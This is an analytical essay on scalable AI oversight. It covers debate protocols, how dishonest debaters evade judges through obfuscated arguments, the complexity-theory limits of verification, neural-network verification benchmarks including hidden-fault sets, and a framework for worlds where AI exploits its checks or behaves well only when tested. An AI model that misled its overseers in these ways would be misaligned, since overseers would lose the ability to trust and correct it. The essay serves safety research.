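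The problem can arise even if an AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A participant in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* observed that selecting for research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. The NeurIPS figures can't show how serious this would be, because those papers came from people with limited skill at misleading reviewers, most of whom weren't trying to.

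In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of the difference between his views and Paul Christiano's comes from a disagreement about whether verification is generally easy. If verification is generally easy, people can hand over almost any work to AI and keep what passes inspection.

The most useful reply to Wentworth concerned computer security. Confirming that a program has no vulnerabilities is very hard, but confirming a particular one is usually easy once somebody points it out. A commenter who had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with a hidden fault thought that laypeople could recognise the faults fairly quickly when shown them. A reviewer could therefore use a second AI to look for flaws. Another commenter asked when the search would end, since finding one flaw after another never establishes that none are left. The reviewer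 needs reason to believe that the second AI would have reported a flaw if there had been one.

### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs compete in a zero-sum debate, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

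"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both debaters always make their best point, it is evidence about all the lines they could have followed.

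To see how strong such a judge could be in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. Each extra turn adds a step to the logical formula that the game evaluates, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

| Statements before the judge decides | What the game evaluates | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
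| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. The second row corresponds to an AI that offers an answer with evidence. The third row adds an opponent who looks for a flaw, which is the help a reviewer needs to decide whether a flaw exists.

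In a small example of the game, the claim is "for every bit *y*, there is a bit *x* different from *y*", where a bit is 0 or 1. Bob denies the claim, so he picks *y* first. Alice defends it, so she then picks *x*, and the judge checks whether the two differ. Alice can always win by picking the opposite bit, so the claim is true. If the order is reversed, the claim becomes "there is a bit *x* that differs from every bit *y*", and Alice has to pick first. Bob can then always win by copying her choice, so this claim is false.

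In both games the judge only compares two bits. With 100 alternating choices there are about 10³⁰ possible games, but the judge checks only one of them, and under perfect play the debater who is right always wins. If Bob picks 0 in the first game and Alice carelessly picks 0 as well, however, the judge compares the bits correctly and rejects a true claim. The judge's work is easy because the debaters have done the hard part, so the accuracy of the verdict depends on how well they play.

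Irving and colleagues also described a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly gives four for 1 to 8, she has to claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two, so Bob challenges that half. She then claims one for 9 to 12 and two for 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second claim. Two more rounds force her to claim that a particular number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge checks this by dividing it by 3. If the limit had 100 digits, about 330 rounds would be enough.

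Bob can choose the right half each time only if he knows the true counts. The best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the limit, so for a 100-digit limit he would need about 10⁵⁰ steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### What the theorem assumes about judges and debaters

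Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They used them to argue that, in principle, the human judge's ability need not limit what an honest AI can be trained to do. A later paper on the theory of debate, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), likewise described the link to PSPACE as "a promising analogy". The comparison leaves a good deal out:

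| In the theorem | With human judges and trained AI |
|---|---|
| The judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem | People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe |
| The judge's final check is always correct | The last step may use concepts that the judge doesn't understand, or the debate may be too long to follow |
| Every statement has one exact meaning | A debater can say something vague and decide later what it meant |
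| One line of argument settles the question | Many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence taken together |
| Both debaters play perfectly | Training finds imperfect play, and may never settle down |

The last row includes a failure that Irving and colleagues described. Both debaters learn to be honest, and because neither lies, they gradually lose the ability to expose lies. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Systems trained against themselves had become excellent at Go despite this kind of risk, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed similar success for debate.

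They hoped that debate would work with human judges above some threshold of competence. Whether people are above it is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the subject, since a judge who is reliable about passport deadlines may not be reliable about ethics.

### Ranking other proposals by complexity class

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same method to other ways of training AI with human feedback. He modeled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that could consult the AI, and assumed the AI could become as powerful as its training required. He then asked which problems the AI would certainly solve if training succeeded perfectly.

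One of the proposals was amplification, in which a person answers a question by passing smaller questions to the AI, and the AI learns to give the answers that the person reaches with this help. A calculation a million steps long illustrates Hubinger's proof. The person does the first step and asks the AI for the result of the other 999,999. The AI's answer has to match what the person would reach by doing the next step and asking about the remaining 999,998, and so on down to the last step, which the person can do alone. An AI that matches the person perfectly on every such question must therefore get the whole calculation right.

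Hubinger placed simple imitation of humans in P, and debate and amplification in PSPACE. Market making, in which one AI predicts what a person will come to believe and another tries to change the prediction, reached EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Versions of amplification and market making that let the person handle texts too long to read reached every decidable problem. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (HCH is an idealised form of amplification), raised ordinary amplification to EXP too.

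A commenter on the original post raised an objection based on these results. If P and PSPACE differ, no machine we can build will solve problems far outside P at scale. A perfectly trained system would solve such problems, so no machine we build will behave like one. The usual safety arguments for these schemes are about perfectly trained systems, so they don't establish that any real system is safe. Hubinger accepted the gist of the objection, though he didn't think it was necessarily bad news, and agreed that designers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect systems.

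Another reader thought the proofs were still worth having as a basic check, much as engineers prefer a learning method that would succeed with unlimited data, even though they never have it. That seems right, but it gives little reason to prefer a scheme because it reaches a larger complexity class. The same reader noted that complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed limits. Satisfiability is NP-complete and multiplication is in P, yet he could solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses and couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together.

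### Experiments with pixels and people

The first experiment on debate used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network as the judge, which saw only four or six pixels of each picture. Two game-playing programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. In one version, the second program had to name its digit at the start, and it counted as winning if any of the nine possible wrong digits succeeded. In the other, it won whenever the judge guessed wrong, so it could in effect switch to a different wrong digit during the debate.

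| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar can change its story | With debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in every version, and it helped most when the liar had to commit to an answer. But neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge saw only true evidence, though the programs chose it selectively. Debaters who write sentences have more freedom to mislead. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play, but left a formal test for later.

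Language models made it possible to automate debates in words. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), models debated hard questions about long texts before a less expert judge, who could decline to answer. One model argued for the correct answer and, as in the digit game, the other was assigned to lie, here by arguing for the most tempting wrong answer. A model trained to win should choose honesty if the honest side beats the best possible liar, but beating a mediocre liar is much weaker evidence that it would.

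The experiments that most changed the theory of debate used human debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates before human judges about physics problems, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string would behave. Dishonest debaters found many ways to avoid defeat, and the researchers changed the rules in response, though one dishonest tactic still worked after all the changes. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, for instance, the researchers introduced cross-examination. An AI system could save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask this copy what it had meant. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since, so it couldn't adjust its story. In theory, cross-examination expands the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers can be checked in exponential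 time.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano called this tactic an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

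They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater says that it has smaller factors, and supports this with a standard test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

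The honest debater knows that one of the first two steps is false, but to say which, they would have to learn something about the factors, and enough such answers would let them factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake they can't locate. In both cases, the judge hears a long argument from one side and a vague doubt from the other.

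Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. Their physics debates worried them more. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater repeatedly adds a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After ten independent claims, a debater with the wrong answer has about a 99.9% chance of having at least one false claim to build on, but doesn't know which claim is false. Honest arguments didn't look very different. In two that were partly expanded, less than half of the tree already contained about 30 points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to favour the honest side.

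The earlier theorems avoided the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, which would let the honest one find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers, so it is very similar to NP. So for debaters with realistic limits, the comparison with PSPACE no longer supports the hope that debate can go far beyond checking a written proof.

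Leike replied that his approach could handle the prime-number example, because an AI could explain to people how the test works. If an AI relied on an intuition that it couldn't support, its evaluators would notice the lack of evidence and reject its work. They would sometimes reject good work as a result, which he thought might be acceptable for alignment research. The policy resembles that of a regulator who approves only systems that come with a proof. But it is harder to apply to an obfuscated argument, because such an argument does include evidence for its conclusion, and nearly all of that evidence is sound.

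### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the model so that the honest debater doesn't need unlimited computation. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. The protocols are "doubly" efficient because the judge must be efficient too.

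One example is an AI that drafts a long legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Lawyers can't read every draft in full. Suppose there are step-by-step instructions for checking a contract, and some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. One AI follows the instructions and records each step. A second AI does the same, and if the records differ, it points to the first step where they do. The two AIs agree on everything before that step, so the judge has to settle only that step, and asks a person about it if it needs human judgement.

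In one of their theorems, the instructions take *T* steps and *S* units of memory. The debaters then need time proportional to *T* log *T*, the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T*, and people answer a constant number of questions, regardless of *T* or *S*. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, a task with a million steps and 1,000 units of memory would take each debater about 20 million steps and the judge about 20,000.

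The protocol needs two competing debaters because it includes human judgements. Theorists proved in the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof relies on examining how the calculation works. The theorem does not hold in general if the calculation consults something that can't be examined this way, such as a person's opinion. Including human judgements makes the formalisation more realistic but loses this result, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recovered part of it by adding an opposing debater.

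Their results still depend on several assumptions:

- The AI can write out its reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time.
- People's judgements behave like a fixed source of answers. In the basic version the same question always gets the same answer. In a later version the answers can vary at random, but each is drawn independently.
- The debaters have learned to predict those judgements, so that they don't have to ask a person at every step.

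The first assumption excludes the cases that troubled Barnes and Christiano. The second debater can find a mistake in the contract by following the same instructions, but nobody has such instructions for finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. An expert's reasons may also come from experience and be hard to spell out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also points out that a calculation can be short in the form that an AI uses and far too long in a form that people can judge. If the conversion cubed the number of steps, for example, an AI would have to write a trillion steps for a 10,000-step calculation, though complexity theorists would call this growth efficient because it is polynomial. The natural solution is to explore only part of the longer version by repeatedly splitting the question into smaller ones, but this brings back the obfuscated arguments.

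### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims. The estimator assigns each claim a probability, and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low and breaks that claim down in turn, until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

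Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the conclusion no longer looks well supported. To rebut this, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is too low, but it has no better estimate to offer because it doesn't know where the flaw is.

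A dishonest estimator could do the same to an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true, the estimator can rate each one at 99%, which lowers the estimated probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, which may be too little for a human judge to detect. The theorem therefore assumes stability, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't greatly change the conclusion. When a correct answer has a stable argument, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

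The standard of success also differs from that of the original PSPACE theorem. The protocol succeeds if, at every equilibrium of the game, the first AI correctly answers almost all questions drawn from a given distribution. An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. This standard leaves open whether training will reach an equilibrium, and it allows errors on rare questions.

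One reader who admired the technical work thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a serious problem, and noted that its authors had said something similar. The result's importance depends on how many of the arguments people care about are stable. A conclusion supported by 100 separate measurements is stable if most of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. The claim that a program has no security holes usually isn't stable, because every part of the program must be sound, and a small doubt about each part adds up to a large doubt about the whole.

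## Does worst-case hardness apply to the cases that occur?

Most hardness theorems that people apply to AI concern the worst case. Myhrvold, Adams, Yao and van Rooij's group all use such theorems, in different ways, to predict what machines or their testers will be unable to do. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues nearly the opposite, that complexity classes reveal little about what any agent can achieve and show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

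Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about whether the instances that people and AI systems encounter in practice resemble the hard ones. The answer varies from problem to problem.

### What solvers give up

The number of possible tours in a travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006 researchers nevertheless found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other tour was shorter. They used lower bounds on tour length. For example, a tour enters and leaves every city once, so its length is at least half the sum of the two shortest roads at each city. The solver used much tighter bounds, and discarded a whole group of tours whenever the bound for the group exceeded the length of the best tour found so far.

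The researchers found an exact answer but gave up generality and any guarantee about how long the calculation would take. It took more than 136 years of processor time, shared among many machines, and a different set of 85,900 points might have taken far longer.

Researchers also gave up exactness for a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 they had a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*. That is less than 5 kilometres of unnecessary travel on a 10,000-kilometre trip. Having the cities on a map also helped. If the distances could be any numbers, no polynomial-time method could guarantee a tour even within a thousand times the shortest length, unless P equals NP. For points on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

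The planning problems that Gwern cites come from a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose program translates each problem into a logical formula. In one problem about airport traffic, the program proved that no plan of 65 steps existed, using a formula with 108 million clauses, then found a plan of 85 steps using a formula with 142 million. It did not determine the length of the shortest plan, which could be from 66 to 85 steps. In a problem about satellites, the formula had 70 million clauses, but its structure evidently helped the solver, which found a plan in 14.5 seconds, excluding translation time, without having to undo a guess.

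These are record-breaking successes, so we can't infer from them how often solvers fail. They show that a large instance of an NP-hard problem can be easy enough to solve, and that accepting a slightly less exact solution can greatly reduce the work.

### Where the hard formulas are

Random formulas show more clearly where the hard instances lie. Suppose we make each clause by picking three of *n* variables at random and negating each with probability one half. With two clauses per variable, nearly every large formula is satisfiable, and solvers quickly find values that work. With eight per variable, nearly every large formula is unsatisfiable, and solvers soon reach contradictions if the formula is of moderate size. The change happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable and becomes more abrupt as *n* grows. Formulas near this ratio take solvers the longest, because a search can set many variables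 before a contradiction reveals that an early choice was wrong.

A short calculation gives roughly the right ratio. Only one of the eight combinations of a clause's three variables makes the clause false, so any given set of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. The average number of solutions for a formula with *m* clauses is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)^*m*,

which falls below 1 when *m*/*n* exceeds about 5.19. The true threshold is lower because the average is misleading. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 200,000 solutions, but some formulas have an enormous number and many have none. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from methods borrowed from statistical physics, and nobody has proved it.

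The threshold applies only to formulas drawn in this way. Rintanen's 85-step plan came from a formula with about 97 clauses per variable, and a random formula with that many three-way clauses per variable would almost certainly have no solution. Even random formulas above the threshold are easy only in a relative sense. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that if the ratio is fixed and high enough to make nearly every formula unsatisfiable, proofs of the kind standard solvers produce grow exponentially in length with *n*. Almost all sufficiently large random formulas at such a ratio are therefore hard for these solvers.

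### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that is exponentially difficult in some important cases. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, later predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately. This does not contradict the theorem about the difficulty of protein folding, because the theorem is about a different problem from the one AlphaFold works on.

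The best-known hardness proofs, from 1998, concern the hydrophobic-polar model. It reduces the 20 standard amino acids to two types, H for those that avoid water and P for those that don't, and places the chain on a grid with one amino acid at each point. A fold's score is the number of pairs of H's that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. On a square grid, the chain HPPH can bend into a square, which makes its ends neighbours and scores 1. The chain HPH always scores 0 because its ends can't be neighbours. Deciding whether a given chain can reach a given score is NP-complete on both square and cubic grids.

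AlphaFold predicts the positions of a real protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence. It learned from protein shapes that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and it also uses the sequences of related proteins. For example, if two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold isn't guaranteed to find the fold with the lowest energy, or to work on every possible sequence.

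The proof relies on sequences that encode instances of another hard problem, and nothing suggests that natural proteins do this. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, since one that took years to find its shape would be useless to a cell. AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't show that the grid problem has a fast method, and the hardness of the grid problem was never good evidence that computers couldn't predict how natural proteins fold. Naam's point may still hold for other tasks in chemistry, such as predicting what an arbitrary new molecule will do, where evolution hasn't selected the easy cases.

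### Checking neural networks

Neural-network verification is closer to AI safety, and its hardness proof and practical results concern the same problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits. If the outputs within those limits are dangerous, a yes answer means the network is unsafe.

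The reduction is from satisfiability with three alternatives per clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. For a clause whose alternatives have the values *a*, *b* and *c*, the network calculates

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)).

For each clause, the network computes a value *y* that is 1 if at least one of the clause's alternatives is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the *y*'s for all *m* clauses, and the total can reach *m* only if the formula is satisfiable. An extra part of the network forces each input to be very close to 0 or 1.

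Katz and his co-authors expected their verification program to do badly in the worst case but reasonably well in practice, as satisfiability solvers do. They tested it on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-warning system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so there are in principle 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider. The program proved one property for 41 of the networks by splitting the problem into cases about 1.5 million times in total, which took 110 hours. It ran out of time on the other four. It also failed to settle whether one network would ever advise a sharp turn when the other aircraft was far above or below.

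*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition in which researchers compare their tools. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, including those the 2017 program had failed to settle, with less than two minutes allowed for each. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement. The best tools also calculate the range of inputs each ReLU could receive, and they don't need to split on a ReLU if that range is entirely positive or entirely negative.

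The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The table gives some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Random satisfiability problems written as networks | 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
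| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The second row reports a direct test of the kind of instance used in the NP-hardness proof. The formulas had up to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable, a range that includes the threshold at 4.27. Four tools solved all of them. But 100 variables is few for a satisfiability solver, so this doesn't show that the tools could handle much larger formulas near the threshold.

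The table also shows that network size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool did better on it. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs probably don't need splitting. The choice of problems matters too, since the transformer set excludes those that a simple method could already prove.

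Another tool, ACT, reported success on all 200 transformer problems, but that result deserves some suspicion. The proposers had also removed most of the problems in which the network was known to fail, so a tool that wrongly approved everything could score well, and the competition penalised ACT for ten incorrect results on other networks.

Hard instances occur without anyone constructing them. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about whether any slight change to a particular image could alter the label given by one of six image classifiers. The tool failed to answer 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each. For one design, a wider network raised the failure rate from 6.6% to 14.3%. The competition included 60 of these questions, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and the tool solved 38.

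The results therefore count against using NP-completeness to predict that verification will fail, but they are far from a safety proof for a modern language model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. It is also easy to state precisely that no slight change to an image alters its label, but nobody has written a comparable specification of a harmful plan, and we would still lack one even if verification were computationally easy.

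### When an opponent picks the instance

Worst cases matter more when somebody benefits from finding them. Quicksort usually needs tens of millions of steps to sort a million items, but an attacker who knows how a website's version works can overload the site by sending it a list that takes about a trillion. Programmers can defend against this by making some of the program's choices random, so that no list is reliably slow unless the attacker can predict the random numbers.

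The verification competition includes problems of this adversarial kind. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. Two tools still solved all 120 ReluSplitter problems. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden faults that standard searches tend to miss. The two best tools found faults in 45 and 39 of its 60 problems, and no other tool found more than 14. Ladner and colleagues report that one of the weaker tools also had eight answers on this set marked incorrect. Someone who wants to hide a fault can evidently defeat most current tools, though not yet the best ones.

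Cryptographers go further and rely on problems that are hard in nearly every instance. A computer makes a secret key at random, so a code would be useless if only one key in a million were hard to break. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this, because an NP-hard problem can have easy typical instances. Much cryptography has depended on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem that probably isn't NP-hard.

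In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on which unproven conjectures are true:

| World | Problems whose answers are quick to check | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All have fast methods | Impossible |
| Heuristica | Some are hard in the worst case, but typical instances are easy | Impossible |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but nobody can use them to hide secrets | Impossible |
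| Minicrypt | Hard instances can hide secrets | Works for people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Hard instances can hide secrets | Strangers can also agree on a key in public |

P differs from NP in four of Impagliazzo's five worlds, but cryptography works in only two of them. So even a proof that P differs from NP would leave open whether typical instances are hard. Most cryptographers work as though we live in Cryptomania, the world where public-key cryptography is possible. Well-designed codes have long resisted attack, which is some evidence that they are right.

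Cryptography gives little support to Adams's claim that an AI would run into such obstacles everywhere, because cryptographers choose problems with no structure an attacker could use. Airports, road maps and natural proteins have a lot of structure, and nobody chose them to be difficult.

### Adversaria and Basinland

Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of AI debate, borrowed Impagliazzo's approach for a talk in October 2025, when he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Edmund Lau was the main author of the written version, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, which describes two extreme worlds where alignment might be difficult for different reasons.

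In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so safety measures have to withstand the worst case. Partial solutions are dangerous because they make people feel safer than they are. In Basinland, alignment is a search problem. Training has "basins of attraction", meaning that if a system starts close enough to good behaviour, training pulls it the rest of the way. Developers therefore have room for some mistakes, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. Basinland still isn't safe, so developers there would need to monitor their systems and respond to accidents.

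Partial solutions are worth more in Basinland than in Adversaria. Suppose a developer has five safety checks, each of which misses 10% of the ways a system could go wrong, and the misses are independent. A fault that arises by accident gets past all five only once in 100,000 times. But if there are a million possible faults, about ten of them would get past every check, and a system looking for a way through needs only one. So the same checks can be judged by their average performance in Basinland, but in Adversaria they have to be judged by the ten faults they all miss. Testing a system on millions of random inputs is also much more informative in Basinland. Yao's coNP-completeness result, which concerns exact checks, matters little in either world.

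Impagliazzo's worlds depend on mathematical facts that nobody can change, such as whether P equals NP, but *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* suggests that the way people train and deploy AI may affect which of Irving's worlds they are in. One company's methods could produce systems that tolerate mistakes while another's produce systems that exploit them. No theorem separates Irving's two worlds, so the comparison with complexity theory is an analogy. It is useful mainly because it prompts people to say which kind of difficulty they are assuming.

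Irving and Lau say we don't know which world we live in. They list questions whose answers might help, such as which kinds of training make alignment robust and whether any oversight method works on systems that surpass humans, but they concede that the questions may not yet be precise enough to settle this.

Some experiments could sharpen these arguments. Researchers could train many copies of a model with small, deliberate errors in the data or the reward, then continue with ordinary training. If most copies drifted back towards good behaviour, that would be evidence of basins. If the errors survived, or became harder to detect in more capable models, that would point towards Adversaria. Researchers could also compare how often a model fails on random tests with how often it fails when another AI searches for its weaknesses, and check whether the gap widens as models improve. Finally, they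 could plant known flaws in an AI's work, as SoundnessBench does with networks, and measure how many the human overseers catch as the AI becomes more capable than the overseers.

Bad results from these experiments would be more informative than good ones, because a capable system in Adversaria might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Irving and Lau make the related point that we could be in Basinland without knowing it, so they favour methods that would help in either world. One is interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, which could help developers both find hidden faults and recognise a good basin.

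## When does a resemblance imply a theorem, and what is it worth otherwise?

Irving's comparison with complexity theory is only an analogy, but some analogies become theorems. In 1734, Leonhard Euler solved a famous problem by treating an infinite expression as if it were finite. His answer was right, but almost the same argument gives an absurd answer. Comparing the two arguments shows what an analogy needs to become a proof.

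### Euler's sum

The problem was to find the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/*n*² over all positive whole numbers *n*. Jacques Bernoulli had failed to find it and publicly asked for help. Euler calculated that the sum was about 1.644934, but he wanted an exact expression.

Pólya (1954), in *Generalization, Specialization, Analogy*, explains how he found one. Euler began with a fact about polynomials, which are sums of finitely many powers of *x*. If a polynomial equals 1 at *x* = 0, its roots (the values of *x* that make it zero) determine the rest of it. For example, if the roots are 1, −1, 2 and −2, and none is repeated, the polynomial must be

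(1 − *x*²)(1 − *x*²/4) = 1 − (1 + 1/4)*x*² + *x*⁴/4.

The number multiplying *x*² is minus the sum of 1/*r*² over the pairs of roots ±*r*.

Euler applied this rule to sin(*x*)/*x*, which equals the infinite series 1 − *x*²/6 + *x*⁴/120 − …. It has the value 1 at *x* = 0, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If it behaves like a polynomial, then

sin(*x*)/*x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²)…

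The coefficient of *x*² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² on the right and −1/6 in the series. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … must therefore be π²/6, which is 1.644934 to six decimal places.

Now multiply the function by *e*ˣ. As Sandifer (2004), in *Basel Problem with Integrals*, points out, *e*ˣ·sin(*x*)/*x* has the same roots and the same value at 0, because *e*ˣ is never zero and *e*⁰ is 1. Euler's rule would therefore give the same infinite product. But *e*ˣ equals 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + …, so

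*e*ˣ·sin(*x*)/*x* = 1 + *x* + (1/2 − 1/6)*x*² + … = 1 + *x* + *x*²/3 + …

Comparing the *x*² terms now gives 1/3 = −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π², so the sum would be −π²/3, or about −3.29, which is impossible because every term is positive.

Pólya calls Euler's step "an outright fallacy" in strict logic, because Euler applied a rule about polynomials to a function that isn't a polynomial. But Pólya thinks Euler had good reasons to trust the result. The exact value matched the decimal value he already had. The same method gave π⁴/90 for the sum of 1/*n*⁴, which also matched a numerical check. Applied to 1 − sin(*x*), it gave 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had already discovered by other means. Euler still kept looking for a better argument, and in 1741 he wrote up a derivation that uses integrals and avoids infinite products.

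All of Euler's early checks tested only the consequences of the step. They were good evidence that the sum was π²/6, but they couldn't show which other functions he could safely treat as polynomials.

### The missing condition

Jacques Hadamard supplied the answer in 1893. His theorem is about functions given by a power series that works for every complex number *x*. Suppose that such a function grows no faster than *e*^(*C*|*x*|) for some constant *C*, that it equals 1 at 0, and that its roots come in pairs ±*r*. Then it must have the form

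*e*^(*bx*) × (1 − *x*²/*r*₁²)(1 − *x*²/*r*₂²)…

for some number *b*. The roots don't determine *b*, and this is the gap in Euler's argument. But sin(*x*)/*x* is an even function, meaning that it has the same value at *x* and −*x*. This is possible only if *b* is 0, so Euler's product is correct. The function *e*ˣ·sin(*x*)/*x* isn't even, and for it *b* is 1.

The limit on growth matters too. If we multiply sin(*x*)/*x* by *e*^(*x*²) instead, the result is even and has the same roots, but it grows too fast for the theorem to apply. Euler's method would then give −5π²/6 for the sum.

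A condition is easy to leave out. Harvard's *Basel problem* (2018), a page for a mathematics course, justifies Euler's product for sin(*x*)/*x* by limited growth and paired roots, but *e*ˣ·sin(*x*)/*x* also meets both conditions.

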